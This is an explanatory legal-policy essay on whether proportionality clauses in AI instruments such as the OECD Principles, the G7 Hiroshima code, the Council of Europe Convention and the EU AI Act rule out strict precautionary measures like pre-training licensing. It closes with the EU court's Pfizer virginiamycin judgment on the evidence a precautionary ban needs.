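# Proportionality clauses in international AI instruments and strict precaution against unlikely catastrophes

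## What proportionality clauses are and why they are accused of bias

Proportionality is a legal principle under which a public authority may restrict people only as far as a legitimate purpose requires. A proportionality clause puts some version of this principle into a law, treaty or declaration by requiring whoever applies the text to match a duty, a use or a restriction to a risk, an aim or a set of benefits. Such clauses are common in European Union law and in international documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Critics claim that they favour letting risky activities proceed. This claim, the permissiveness charge, matters most for strict measures, meaning bans, halts and licensing rules that stop an activity before anyone has proved harm. Other writers complain that officials frightened by unlikely disasters hold back useful technology, and some of them see proportionality as a remedy.

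### The three-stage test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court once applied the principle to strike down a ban on puffed-rice sweets, many of them shaped like Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses. The ban was meant to stop shoppers from mistaking the sweets for chocolate, but the court found that mandatory labels would have protected shoppers equally well while intruding less on the makers. The EU's Court of Justice has often reasoned the same way. In its judgment on the German beer purity law, it held that an informative label could serve the same purpose as a rule reserving the name "beer" for drinks of a prescribed quality. Remien (2012), in *Principle of Proportionality*, points to numerous cases in which a duty to inform made an outright prohibition unjustifiable.

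Lawyers divide the test into three stages. A court checks first that the measure serves its aim (suitability), then that no milder measure would serve the aim equally well (necessity), and finally that the burden is not excessive even when no milder measure would do (balancing). The puffed-rice ban was suitable, because keeping the sweets off the shelves prevented confusion, but it failed on necessity. Alexy (2014), in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, ties suitability and necessity to what is factually possible and balancing to what is legally possible. Disputes over the first two stages are therefore largely about evidence, while disputes over balancing are about how much weight the competing interests deserve.

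EU law formally includes all three stages. *Proportionality as a matrix principle promoting the effectiveness of EU law* (Lenaerts, 2021) summarises the principle as a rule that authorities may not exceed what is necessary to achieve the public-interest objectives they pursue. On balancing, guidelines from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quote an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court, who wrote that a measure interfering with fundamental rights is proportionate only if its disadvantages are not disproportionate to its aims. In practice the Court relies heavily on necessity. Remien has the impression that balancing plays a marginal role in its free-movement cases, and that when the judges write "not disproportionate", they occasionally seem to be deciding whether the measure was necessary.

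The proportionality principle developed as a limit on state power. Prussian administrative courts used an early form of it to check police discretion, and the jurist Fritz Fleiner summarized it by saying that the police must not shoot sparrows with cannons. In this classic form, the restriction has to be proportionate, but the activity it restricts does not. Some AI clauses apply the test to the use of AI itself, so the wording matters, but much of the suspicion that proportionality is biased comes from the classic form.

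### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle addresses a different worry, that authorities wait too long. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use the lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This rule is modest because it applies only to grave threats and rules out one excuse for delay without requiring anyone to act. The word "cost-effective" also brings a form of proportionality into the principle.

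Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, compares Rio with a stronger version, the Wingspread Declaration, which came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists. Wingspread calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, without requiring that the harm be serious or the measure cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. A regulator who could comply with Rio by ordering more monitoring would, under Wingspread, expect the developer to justify going ahead.

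Both versions concern scientific uncertainty, which is different from a small probability. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) distinguishes three cases. Sometimes analysts know the odds, as when an activity carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Sometimes they know only a range, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 10%, which he calls bounded uncertainty. In pure Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, they can describe the bad outcome but cannot assign it any probability. These cases differ by degree, since a narrow range is almost as useful as a number and a range from 1% to 99% is almost no help. He notes that some people appear to see AI as creating an uncertain risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction.

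The distinction determines which objection a strict measure faces. If everybody agrees that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration adds little, because there is no scientific doubt to use as a reason for inaction, and the dispute is over whether one in a thousand is enough to justify the measure. If nobody knows the chance, opponents can object that the danger is unproven, which is the objection Principle 15 was written to answer.

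### Binding law and political commitments

The consequences of breaching a proportionality clause depend on the legal status of the text that contains it. The EU treaties bind the Union's institutions to proportionality, and the Court of Justice can annul an act that breaches it. Member states that restrict free movement face the same test. A political commitment, such as a conference declaration by governments, gives courts no such power, so a company cannot have a licensing scheme annulled for breaching a declaration alone. Governments can still criticize each other for ignoring the declaration, and officials can cite it when they draft or resist a rule.

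Principles in non-binding texts do sometimes become binding. The Rio Declaration is a political document, but the EC Treaty, now part of the EU treaties, made precaution a basis of environmental policy, and by 2003 variations on the precautionary principle had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Sunstein also reports a claim that the principle had become, or was becoming, binding customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states, though the specialists he cites were divided on this. A proportionality clause in a non-binding AI text could become binding in a similar way, or it could influence what officials consider reasonable without ever becoming enforceable.

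### The permissiveness charge

The fullest version of the charge in AI law is in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. She writes about risk regulation, a wider subject than proportionality clauses. Risk regulation is commonly understood to measure and reduce risks, and to largely accept those that remain in exchange for economic and social benefits. The charge also applies to proportionality clauses because a risk-based law typically needs some rule for matching duties to risks. One such rule is a scaling clause, which increases duties as the risk grows and doesn't mention benefits.

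Kaminski starts from the word "risk", which she distinguishes from a danger to be avoided because people take on a risk for the sake of a benefit. A legislature that classes the harms of AI as risks has therefore partly accepted the activity that causes them, and what remains is to make it safer. She borrows legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for this habit of repairing a technology so that people can use it, without first asking whether they should. In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a summary of the argument published by Lawfare, she describes choosing risk regulation as choosing to develop and use AI systems in the first place.

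Kaminski's evidence is a comparison of laws and proposals from the United States and the EU, including the draft of the EU's AI Act. Bans on particular uses appeared in the EU draft, in a Washington State bill and arguably in the EU's data protection regulation. None of the texts contained a true licensing regime. Kaminski wrote before the EU adopted the final Act, so her comparison covers an early stage, but it shows that lawmakers in both places favored impact assessments over stricter tools.

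It does not show that they had to. Kaminski points out that some of the most robust risk regulation in the United States is precautionary. The Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both ban general use until they judge a medicine or a reactor safe enough. She treats the correctionist tendency as a matter of degree, which grows as a regime uses fewer bans and moves further from central licensing. She also allows that risk regulation is arguably well suited to precautions against large catastrophes, though she doubts that anyone can identify all such dangers beforehand. Her complaint is most persuasive for harms that are hard to quantify, such as injuries to dignity. It applies less easily to human extinction, because the size of that harm is clear and only its probability is hard to measure.

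### The case against precaution

The opposite complaint is that precaution considers the risks of an activity but ignores the risks of regulating it. Sunstein makes this complaint about the strong precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on those who create potential risks and requires regulation even when no one has shown that significant harm is likely. An agency that withholds a new drug protects patients from its side effects but also denies them its cure. Applied consistently, the strong principle would rule out approving the drug, refusing it and every compromise in between, so Sunstein concludes that it gives no direction.

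People nonetheless feel that the precautionary principle guides them, and Sunstein attributes this to what they overlook. A loss bothers them more than missing out on a gain of the same size. They fix on a terrible outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. They also tend to trust nature over technology, fear whatever comes easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation elsewhere in the system. His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) extends the criticism. Sunstein says in the 2003 article that even a low risk may justify regulation and that spending to prevent a small chance of disaster makes sense, so his criticism is not an argument against guarding against remote disasters as such. His later work considers special rules for catastrophic harm.

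Castro and McLaughlin (2019) apply the complaint to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. They propose replacing the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle". They argue that most innovations help society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and regulate case by case where markets, liability and existing law fall short. As a warning against precaution, they cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnourishment in African countries that delayed approval.

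They accept the precautionary principle for nuclear power, however, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. Their case against precaution in AI therefore depends on the factual premise that AI does not belong in the same category. Their support for that premise is thin. They dismiss fears of catastrophe by citing a robotics executive and an AI researcher who ridicule the idea of machines turning on humanity. A reader who assigns even a small probability to an AI catastrophe could accept the innovation principle and still apply the nuclear exception to AI. An article on Lawfare argues that when a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, regulators may choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and that AI is a prime example.

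In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) frames the dispute as a choice between two legal defaults: allowing innovation until someone shows it is harmful, or restricting it until someone shows it is safe. He prefers the first and appeals to proportionality to support it. He accepts that some risks call for a degree of precaution, but says critics must prove those risks with methods that weigh costs against benefits. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life". If the "or" means that any one of these qualities is enough, a catastrophic but improbable harm would qualify for those controls, but it would not if all of them are required.

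### What "structurally rules out" could mean

People who say that proportionality structurally rules out strict precaution may be making any of three claims.

- Impossibility: no strict measure can ever pass the test, whatever the facts.
- Default: a strict measure can pass, but the starting presumption or the burden of proof favours permission, so that missing evidence counts against the restriction.
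- Use: neither the words nor the test favours permission, and officials merely apply the clause as if it did.

A single strict measure that passes a proportionality test would refute the impossibility claim, and EU case law already leaves room for one. Remien reports that a state may require prior authorisation where a later check would come too late to be effective. A check made after a catastrophe that kills everyone would clearly come too late, although a state would still have to show that the danger is real. The American drug and reactor regimes also support this view, though no European court has tested them.

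The claim about defaults has more support. In free-movement cases, the member state bears the burden of proving that its measure is suitable and proportionate. It must submit an analysis backed by facts, and it loses if those facts do not exist. Lawmakers can allocate the burden differently, as the drug regime does, so this bias comes from particular rules rather than from the idea of matching measures to risks. Kaminski's survey of AI laws bears mainly on the claim about use, since she found that policymakers repeatedly chose the same few tools although risk regulation offers others. If she is right, rewriting a clause may change little until the people who apply it also change their habits.

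### The test measure

An invented rule, the test measure, makes these claims easier to check. It bars developers from training an AI model above a set amount of computation until an independent body accepts their safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Because it is a licensing rule, it counts as a strict measure. Castro and McLaughlin would class it among policies that treat AI as too dangerous unless proven safe, which they call "Mother may I?" regulation.

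Suppose the test measure delays the most capable models by two years and costs $2 trillion. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1.0% without any new rule, and that the alternatives change this chance as follows.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 1.0% | none |
| Evaluation and reporting duties alone | 0.97% | 0.03 |
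| Test measure | 0.9% | 0.10 |
| Permanent ban | 0.85% | 0.15 |

These numbers are assumptions chosen to examine each stage of the proportionality test, not estimates of the danger from AI or the consequences of slowing it down. The test measure is suitable because it is assumed to lower the risk. Evaluation and reporting duties are milder but achieve only 30% of its risk reduction, so whether they make it unnecessary depends on how strictly a court reads "equally well". The permanent ban reduces the risk 1.5 times as much as the test measure, but the test measure is milder. At the balancing stage, a court must weigh a two-year delay and $2 trillion against a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies.

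The table also assumes that regulators know the probability, which in reality they don't. Fixing the figures isolates the effect of the weighing method. If the probability were a range or unknown, instead of 1.0%, regulators would first have to decide whether there was enough evidence to support the same measure.

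## What the clauses say must be proportionate, and to what

A company could use a proportionality clause to resist the test measure only if the clause limits governments. Many proportionality clauses in AI documents limit only developers. They set out how much care a developer should take, which gives the developer no argument against regulation. Whether a clause obstructs strict precaution therefore depends on its exact wording, which varies widely between documents.

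### Four questions to ask of a clause

A reader can classify a clause by whom it binds, what must be proportionate to what, and who has to justify the result. The three types of clause differ on these points, as these invented examples show.

- Scaling clause: "Developers must test their systems in proportion to the risk." This binds developers and matches testing to risk. Benefits play no part, and the sentence leaves open who has to justify the amount of testing.
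- Means-end clause: "Governments must show that each restriction on AI goes no further than public safety requires." This binds governments, matches restrictions to an aim, and makes the government justify them.
- Benefit-balancing clause: "A developer may release a system only after showing that its benefits outweigh its risks." This binds developers, compares benefits with risks, and puts the burden on the developer.

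A clause's type alone does not determine which side it favors. Suppose someone rewrote the means-end example to cover AI itself: "Nobody may use a more powerful AI system than a legitimate aim requires." A company that wanted to deploy a very large model would have to explain why a smaller one would not do. The test is the same, but it protects the public from needlessly powerful AI rather than companies from excessive regulation.

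Wording also determines whether a clause sets a maximum, a minimum or both. If restrictions may not "exceed" what is necessary, a government can breach the clause only by doing too much. If precautions must be "commensurate" with the risk, the clause rules out both elaborate precautions against a trivial danger and token precautions against a grave one.

### Limits on acceptable risk

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. This standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, contains what are usually called the OECD Principles. The OECD's ministerial council last revised the text in May 2024.

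The word "proportionate" does not appear in the operative part of the revised text. Under principle 1.4, AI systems should function appropriately and not "pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks", including when people misuse them in foreseeable ways. People should also be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks "causing undue harm" or shows undesired behavior. Elsewhere the principles recommend human oversight, safeguards against misuse, and disclosure, all "appropriate to the context".

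These words imply that some risk is tolerable without fixing how much. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers 2024), following the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, sets out four possible goals for a regulator: to eliminate all risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or to balance lower risk against the costs of regulation. "Unreasonable" is compatible with the second and fourth goals. A reader may treat it as a fixed limit that applies whatever the benefits, or may argue that a risk is reasonable whenever it is worth taking, which would make the benefits relevant. The OECD text does not settle the matter or assign a burden of proof, although it makes those who deploy or operate AI accountable for respecting the principles.

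The OECD's original 2019 wording referred only to an "unreasonable safety risk", without mentioning security, and had no provision on undue harm or on overriding a system. The new provision is precautionary in a limited sense, since the means of shutting a system down should exist before any harm occurs. But it concerns systems that already exist, and the phrase "as appropriate" allows exceptions. A requirement for approval before training, as in the test measure, would go much further.

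A separate part of the document, addressed to governments, does favor development. It recommends that governments promote a policy environment that helps AI move from research to deployment, and that they adapt their regulations "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". An opponent of the test measure could cite both passages. A supporter could answer that both concern trustworthy AI, and that a system without an accepted safety case cannot yet be called trustworthy. The preference for development comes from this industrial policy advice, not from the words about unreasonable risk.

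An OECD blog post about the revision makes the principles sound narrower than they are. *Evolving with innovation* (2024) describes them as addressing tangible risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD handles in other ways, such as horizon scanning. An official who accepted this description might leave AI catastrophes out of the assessment altogether, which would make the clause more permissive in practice than its wording requires. However, principle 1.4 has no exception for dangers that nobody has yet observed, and the post carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views.

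OECD recommendations are political commitments and are not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to them to do their best to carry them out. By the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the principles.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, set a firmer limit in its Hiroshima AI Process. The process's October 2023 guiding principles for organizations developing advanced AI list conduct that is "not acceptable". Organizations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in a way that undermines democratic values, is particularly harmful to individuals or communities, facilitates terrorism, enables criminal misuse, or poses "substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". The list has no exception for benefits, so a developer could not defend a system that poses substantial risks by arguing that it might cure diseases.

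The sentence begins with a singular "way that undermines" but continues with plural verbs, so "not acceptable" might apply to a way of working or to the systems themselves. The G7's more detailed code of conduct, one of the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, uses "in ways that undermine" instead. This makes the grammar consistent and suggests that only certain ways of developing a system are unacceptable. A developer could then argue that better safeguards make the same system acceptable. The code also replaces "enable criminal misuse" with "promote criminal misuse". This is weaker, since a company can enable a crime through carelessness but would hardly promote one without meaning to.

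Even the weaker version of the limit could support more caution than the test measure. If a 1% chance of killing everyone counts as a substantial risk, and it is hard to see why it would not, then a developer who creates that chance is acting unacceptably, however much would be lost by delaying. But the code is voluntary and does not define "substantial", so in practice the companies it addresses decide whether they have exceeded the limit.

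### Clauses that scale with the risk

The Hiroshima documents also contain the plainest scaling clause in any international AI text. After the list of unacceptable conduct, the G7 leaders call on organizations to follow eleven principles "commensurate to the risks". The principles include testing systems before and after release, reporting their limitations publicly, protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and investing in safety research. The clause is not legally binding, but it clearly ties developers' precautions to the risk, and the G7 leaders do not invite developers to do less because a system is useful.

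The code of conduct makes the clause more specific by naming risks that deserve attention. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city or community. A developer therefore cannot easily dismiss severe dangers as outside the clause. The clause mentions benefits only for cyber capabilities, which it says may have useful defensive applications and "might be appropriate to include in a system".

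A third document, which the Hiroshima Process addressed to all AI actors and not only developers, drops the scaling clause. Under it, these actors should apply the eleven principles "when and as relevant and appropriate". This wording gives them even less guidance because it does not identify what makes a precaution appropriate.

None of the three documents limits what a government may do, so a government could adopt the test measure without departing from any of them. The developer documents call on organizations to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and they recognize that jurisdictions will take their own approaches.

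The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, wrote a scaling clause that does apply to governments. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to adopt laws or other measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the draft published by PACE, the organization's parliamentary assembly, these measures must be "graduated and differentiated" as needed, depending on how severe and probable the adverse impacts are. The European Commission (2025) described the treaty in nearly the same terms when it proposed that the EU join.

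An opponent could argue that the test measure is not graduated, since it imposes the same halt on every developer above the computation threshold. A supporter could reply that the measure does distinguish between cases, because smaller models fall below the threshold and developers who show in a safety case that their system is safe may proceed. The Convention's explanatory report would not settle this argument, because according to the Council of Europe (2024) it may help readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation.

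The Convention also requires parties to assess whether they need a moratorium, a ban or another appropriate measure on the use of an AI system when its risks may be incompatible with human rights standards. This duty does not require them to adopt a ban, and it concerns the use of AI, whereas the test measure stops training. Still, a treaty that requires governments to consider a moratorium cannot exclude moratoriums as disproportionate in principle, which is strong evidence against the claim that a proportionality clause rules out strict measures.

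For now the treaty has little legal force. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states.

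Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Portfolio cites, still bars a signatory from acting in a way that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio also reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal of support. If the AI convention takes effect, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor compliance. The conference will not be a court or have the power to impose sanctions, so a company could not ask it to annul the test measure.

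Parties can also choose how to cover private companies, which train most of the largest models. They can apply the Convention's principles to companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take other measures that serve the treaty's purpose. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act and, where relevant, other EU laws. Within the EU, then, how strictly developers can be regulated depends mostly on EU law.

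### How a scaling clause can demand more caution

A clause that scales intervention to risk can require more intervention as the stakes rise, although critics sometimes treat any reference to proportionality as a reason for restraint. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the Council of Europe's draft names the same two factors, so neither allows a regulator to look at probability alone.

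Suppose one AI system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 100 people, and another has a one in a thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected loss of 10 lives for the first system and 8 million for the second. A regulator who looked only at probability would worry a hundred times more about the first system. But if the regulator followed a scaling clause and multiplied probability by severity, they would demand far heavier precautions for the second, even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen.

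Neither text requires multiplying the two factors, so whoever applies the clause can choose how to combine them. They could give extra weight to irreversible harms, which would strengthen the case for precaution, or disregard chances below some minimum, which would weaken it. The clause does exclude the argument that a disaster needs no response simply because it is unlikely.

By the same reasoning, a milder measure can breach a scaling clause. In the invented figures for the test measure, evaluation and reporting duties would lower the chance of catastrophe from 1.0% to 0.97%, so a developer who complied fully would still leave nearly all of the risk in place. That would not matter under a clause that only forbids excess, but critics could fairly call such precautions too weak under a clause that requires them to be commensurate with the risk.

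One weakness of a scaling clause, for a cautious reader, is that its strongest available response may still be too weak. None of the eleven Hiroshima principles calls for a developer to stop, so a developer who follows them more rigorously will test and report more and guard the model more closely, but will keep building it. Only the separate sentence on unacceptable conduct supports a halt. The Convention avoids this problem because it requires governments to consider bans and moratoriums, among other measures.

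The other weakness is that precautions can rise with the risk only if someone has estimated the risk. When the probability of a danger is unknown, an official may assume it is low and require few precautions. The wording does not require this. If a clause makes duties depend on severity as well as probability, the official can still take the known severity into account.

### Limits on EU lawmakers

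In EU law, the main constraint on the test measure would be Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, a means-end clause that binds the EU's institutions. Under it, the content and form of Union action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve ..." (quoted in Ebers). A protocol to the Treaties requires the institutions to justify their draft laws, and requires burdens on governments, businesses and citizens to be "minimised and commensurate with the objective to be achieved".

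The permissiveness charge has a basis here. The words "shall not exceed" limit how far EU action can go but set no minimum, so the EU could not breach the clause by leaving AI unregulated, though other parts of EU law may require protection. Under Article 5(4), officials have to defend a strict rule but not a decision to prepare no rule at all, which gives an institution that wants to avoid legal trouble some reason to do too little.

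How strict the ceiling is depends on the objective. If EU lawmakers aimed only to reduce the danger from AI, an opponent could argue that reporting duties achieve that. If they decided that the chance of catastrophe must not exceed 0.9%, reporting duties would fall short. In the invented figures, two options meet that target, and the test measure is the milder one. The same clause therefore leaves more room for strict measures when lawmakers set an ambitious level of protection. The clause ties their target to the objectives of the Treaties, but a court would be unlikely to find that protecting people's lives and safety falls outside those objectives.

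Recital 26 of the AI Act contains a different clause, which is a scaling clause. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains the reasons for a law and guides its interpretation but creates no duties itself. Recital 26 states that the EU should use a risk-based approach to introduce "a proportionate and effective set of binding rules for AI systems", and that the type and content of the rules should follow "the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate". The Act applies this idea through four risk categories, usually called unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

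Recital 26 presents prohibitions as part of a proportionate scheme. Its next sentence concludes that it is "therefore necessary to prohibit certain unacceptable AI practices", and only then turns to requirements for high-risk systems and duties of transparency. The word "therefore" shows that the drafters derived the bans from the demand for proportionate rules and did not list them as an exception to it. The test measure would still be new, because the Act bans particular practices and does not make developers of the largest models wait for approval before training. But recital 26 does not support the objection that bans are inherently disproportionate.

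### Should benefits count?

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, believes that the AI Act is stricter in many places than its risk-based approach allows. He accepts that approach, but in his view the Act fails to follow it and so regulates some areas too much and others too little. His main objection is that the Act lacks a proper risk-benefit analysis. He argues that lawmakers looked mainly at threats to health, safety and fundamental rights and neglected what society would lose by using AI too little. He notes that the European Parliament has described the underuse of AI as a major threat.

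Ebers bases part of his argument on Kaminski's point that people accept risks for the sake of benefits. Both think risk regulation assumes this. Kaminski saw it as a reason to distrust the language of risk, while Ebers concludes that a regulator who claims to manage risk ought to count the benefits.

Ebers also objects that the Act lists the practices it bans without giving criteria for what makes a risk unacceptable, and that it classes many systems as high-risk because of the field in which they are used, regardless of the danger each system poses. His examples include tools that find duplicates in a dataset. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties by demonstrating and documenting that its system does not belong in the category, which places the burden of justification on the provider, as a precautionary rule would.

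One of Ebers's objections would also apply to the test measure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a figure the Commission can revise. Ebers calls computation a poor guide to danger, because a model's design, training and context also matter and a smaller model can be just as risky. He is right that any such threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. That is a reason to improve the trigger or add others, but it does not show that requiring approval before training is too strict, because the same objection would apply to a mild rule that used the same threshold.

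The objection about benefits is less persuasive as a reading of the Act. The passage of Recital 26 that Ebers quotes ties the rules to the intensity and scope of risks and does not mention benefits. He infers their relevance from what he sees as the Act's underlying purpose, which is to strike an optimal balance between innovation and protection. Weighing benefits may be sensible policy, and the third stage of the legal test would require a court to consider a rule's burdens anyway. But a law that scales duties to risk without offsetting them against benefits does what the recital describes. At one point the Act does require the Commission to consider the magnitude and likelihood of benefits, when it adds or modifies uses on the high-risk list. Benefits are one factor among several in that decision, and Ebers would like them to be an independent criterion.

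He acknowledges support for the paper from CCIA Europe, an association that represents technology companies, but says the views are his own. Besides arguing that companies should have more freedom, he argues that a risk-based law protects fundamental rights poorly, because it invites lawmakers to trade them off against other interests and may lead them to dismiss severe harm to individuals. Where rights are at stake, he would give benefits less weight than the risk-based approach does.

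Weighing benefits against risks does not always favor the developer. Ebers notes that under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer may treat certain risks as acceptable if the benefits of the device outweigh them. He applies this rule to devices that use AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. Such a device may be more accurate than a transparent one, so its opacity can be an acceptable risk if the manufacturer demonstrates that the benefits outweigh it. This benefit-balancing clause puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who cannot rely on it without evidence of benefit.

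A clause of this kind could be very demanding if applied to the largest AI models. A developer would have to show that the expected gains from a model justify a 1% chance of killing everyone, and no agreed method exists for showing this. If the burden of proof fell on the government instead, the same uncertainty would count against restricting the model.

Declarations from international summits tend to mention benefits without settling how much weight they should carry. At the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Ebers reports that it calls for countries to take account of the risks of AI and, where appropriate, to consider classifying those risks according to their own circumstances and laws. The declaration also mentions benefits, but it has no rule for weighing them against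 the risks and assigns no burden of proof. A government could cite it for or against the test measure, and no court could enforce either reading.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument and legal status | Type of clause | Whom it addresses | Room for strict measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles, non-binding | Limit on "unreasonable" risk; role of benefits unclear | Those who deploy or operate AI; separate policy advice for governments | Open, though the policy advice favors innovation |
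| Hiroshima principles and code for developers, voluntary | Scaling, plus a separate list of unacceptable conduct | Organizations that develop advanced AI | Supports a halt where risks are "substantial"; does not limit governments |
| Hiroshima principles for all AI actors, voluntary | None beyond "relevant and appropriate" | Everyone involved with AI | Does not limit governments |
| Council of Europe Convention, a treaty not yet in force | Scaling, by severity and probability | States and the EU | Explicit: parties must consider a moratorium or ban |
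| Bletchley Declaration, political commitment | Mentions risks and benefits; no rule for weighing them | Signatory governments | Open |
| Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, binding | Means-end | EU institutions | Yes, if the institutions can show that the objective requires it |
| Recital 26 of the AI Act, a guide to interpretation | Scaling | EU lawmakers and those who interpret the Act | Explicit for certain prohibited practices |
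| Medical Device Regulation, binding | Benefit-balancing | Manufacturers | Yes: the manufacturer must show that benefits outweigh the risks |

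## How much evidence of risk a strict measure needs

None of these clauses sets an evidence threshold, the minimum evidence of risk a decision-maker needs before acting. The EU's Court of First Instance had to set one when a drug company challenged a ban on an animal feed additive. Its judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), is a useful precedent for supporters of the test measure because the court upheld the ban although scientists had not proved the danger and the EU's own expert committee had not recommended a ban.

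### The antibiotic and the disputed science

Virginiamycin is an antibiotic that farmers gave to pigs and poultry in very low doses to make them grow faster. For more than thirty years, that was its only use. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family of antibiotics that includes two treatments for people. French doctors had long prescribed one of them, pristinamycin. The other, Synercid, was new and was available in the United States but not yet in the EU. Doctors seldom needed either, but some dangerous hospital bacteria were becoming resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment, and a streptogramin might soon be the last drug that worked.

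The fear was that bacteria in treated farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, which would then also resist the human drugs. Researchers had observed some resistance in the animals. Both sides in the lawsuit accepted that nobody had proved that streptogramin resistance passed to people or developed in them.

Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998, relying on a report from its state veterinary laboratory. The laboratory noted that the same resistance gene had been found in bacteria from animals and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. It conceded that Danish public health faced no serious risk at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, but warned that they might need them later.

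In July 1998 the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition reported that Denmark had supplied no new evidence of resistance transferring to people, and that a full risk assessment would require figures on how much resistance came from livestock. The committee was firmly convinced that no harm would occur while scientists gathered those figures, and very probably none for some years afterwards. It said monitoring would reveal any significant rise in resistance in the meantime. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as evidence that resistance could spread under natural conditions, but the committee replied that the study contained nothing new.

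Other expert bodies had reached the opposite conclusion. The Health Council of the Netherlands admitted that nobody knew how much growth promoters contributed to resistance in people, but it considered phasing them out justified and necessary. A British House of Lords committee heard from industry scientists, including a Pfizer employee, and recommended withdrawing antibiotics like virginiamycin, by voluntary agreement if possible and by law if not.

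In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned four antibiotics as feed additives, including virginiamycin, and left four others on the market. The Council described the ban as an interim measure and told the European Commission to re-examine it by the end of 2000 in light of new research. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the regulation.

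### More than conjecture, less than proof

The court held that the Council did not have to wait for conclusive evidence. Precaution is meant to prevent harm, so requiring the harm to appear first would defeat its purpose. But *The Precautionary Principle*, Segnana's (2002) commentary on the judgment, also quotes the court's statement that a preventive measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. An authority may act if the available data adequately support the suspected risk, even when they do not settle whether it is real or how large it is.

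Pfizer accused the EU institutions of demanding zero risk. The court agreed that they could not demand this, since nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm, but found that they had not done so.

The threshold also requires an authority, before acting, to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow from experts who meet standards of "excellence, independence and transparency". The authority may depart from their advice, because the experts have no political responsibility for the decision, but it must give reasons at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion it rejects. The Council met this condition partly by drawing on the committee's analysis, though it reached a different conclusion.

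The court held that the committee's one-line dismissal of the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion, because it gave no reasons and the committee had not followed its own rules of procedure. The institutions would normally have needed a proper opinion, but the court excused them because the committee's earlier report, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had already given them enough information to evaluate the study.

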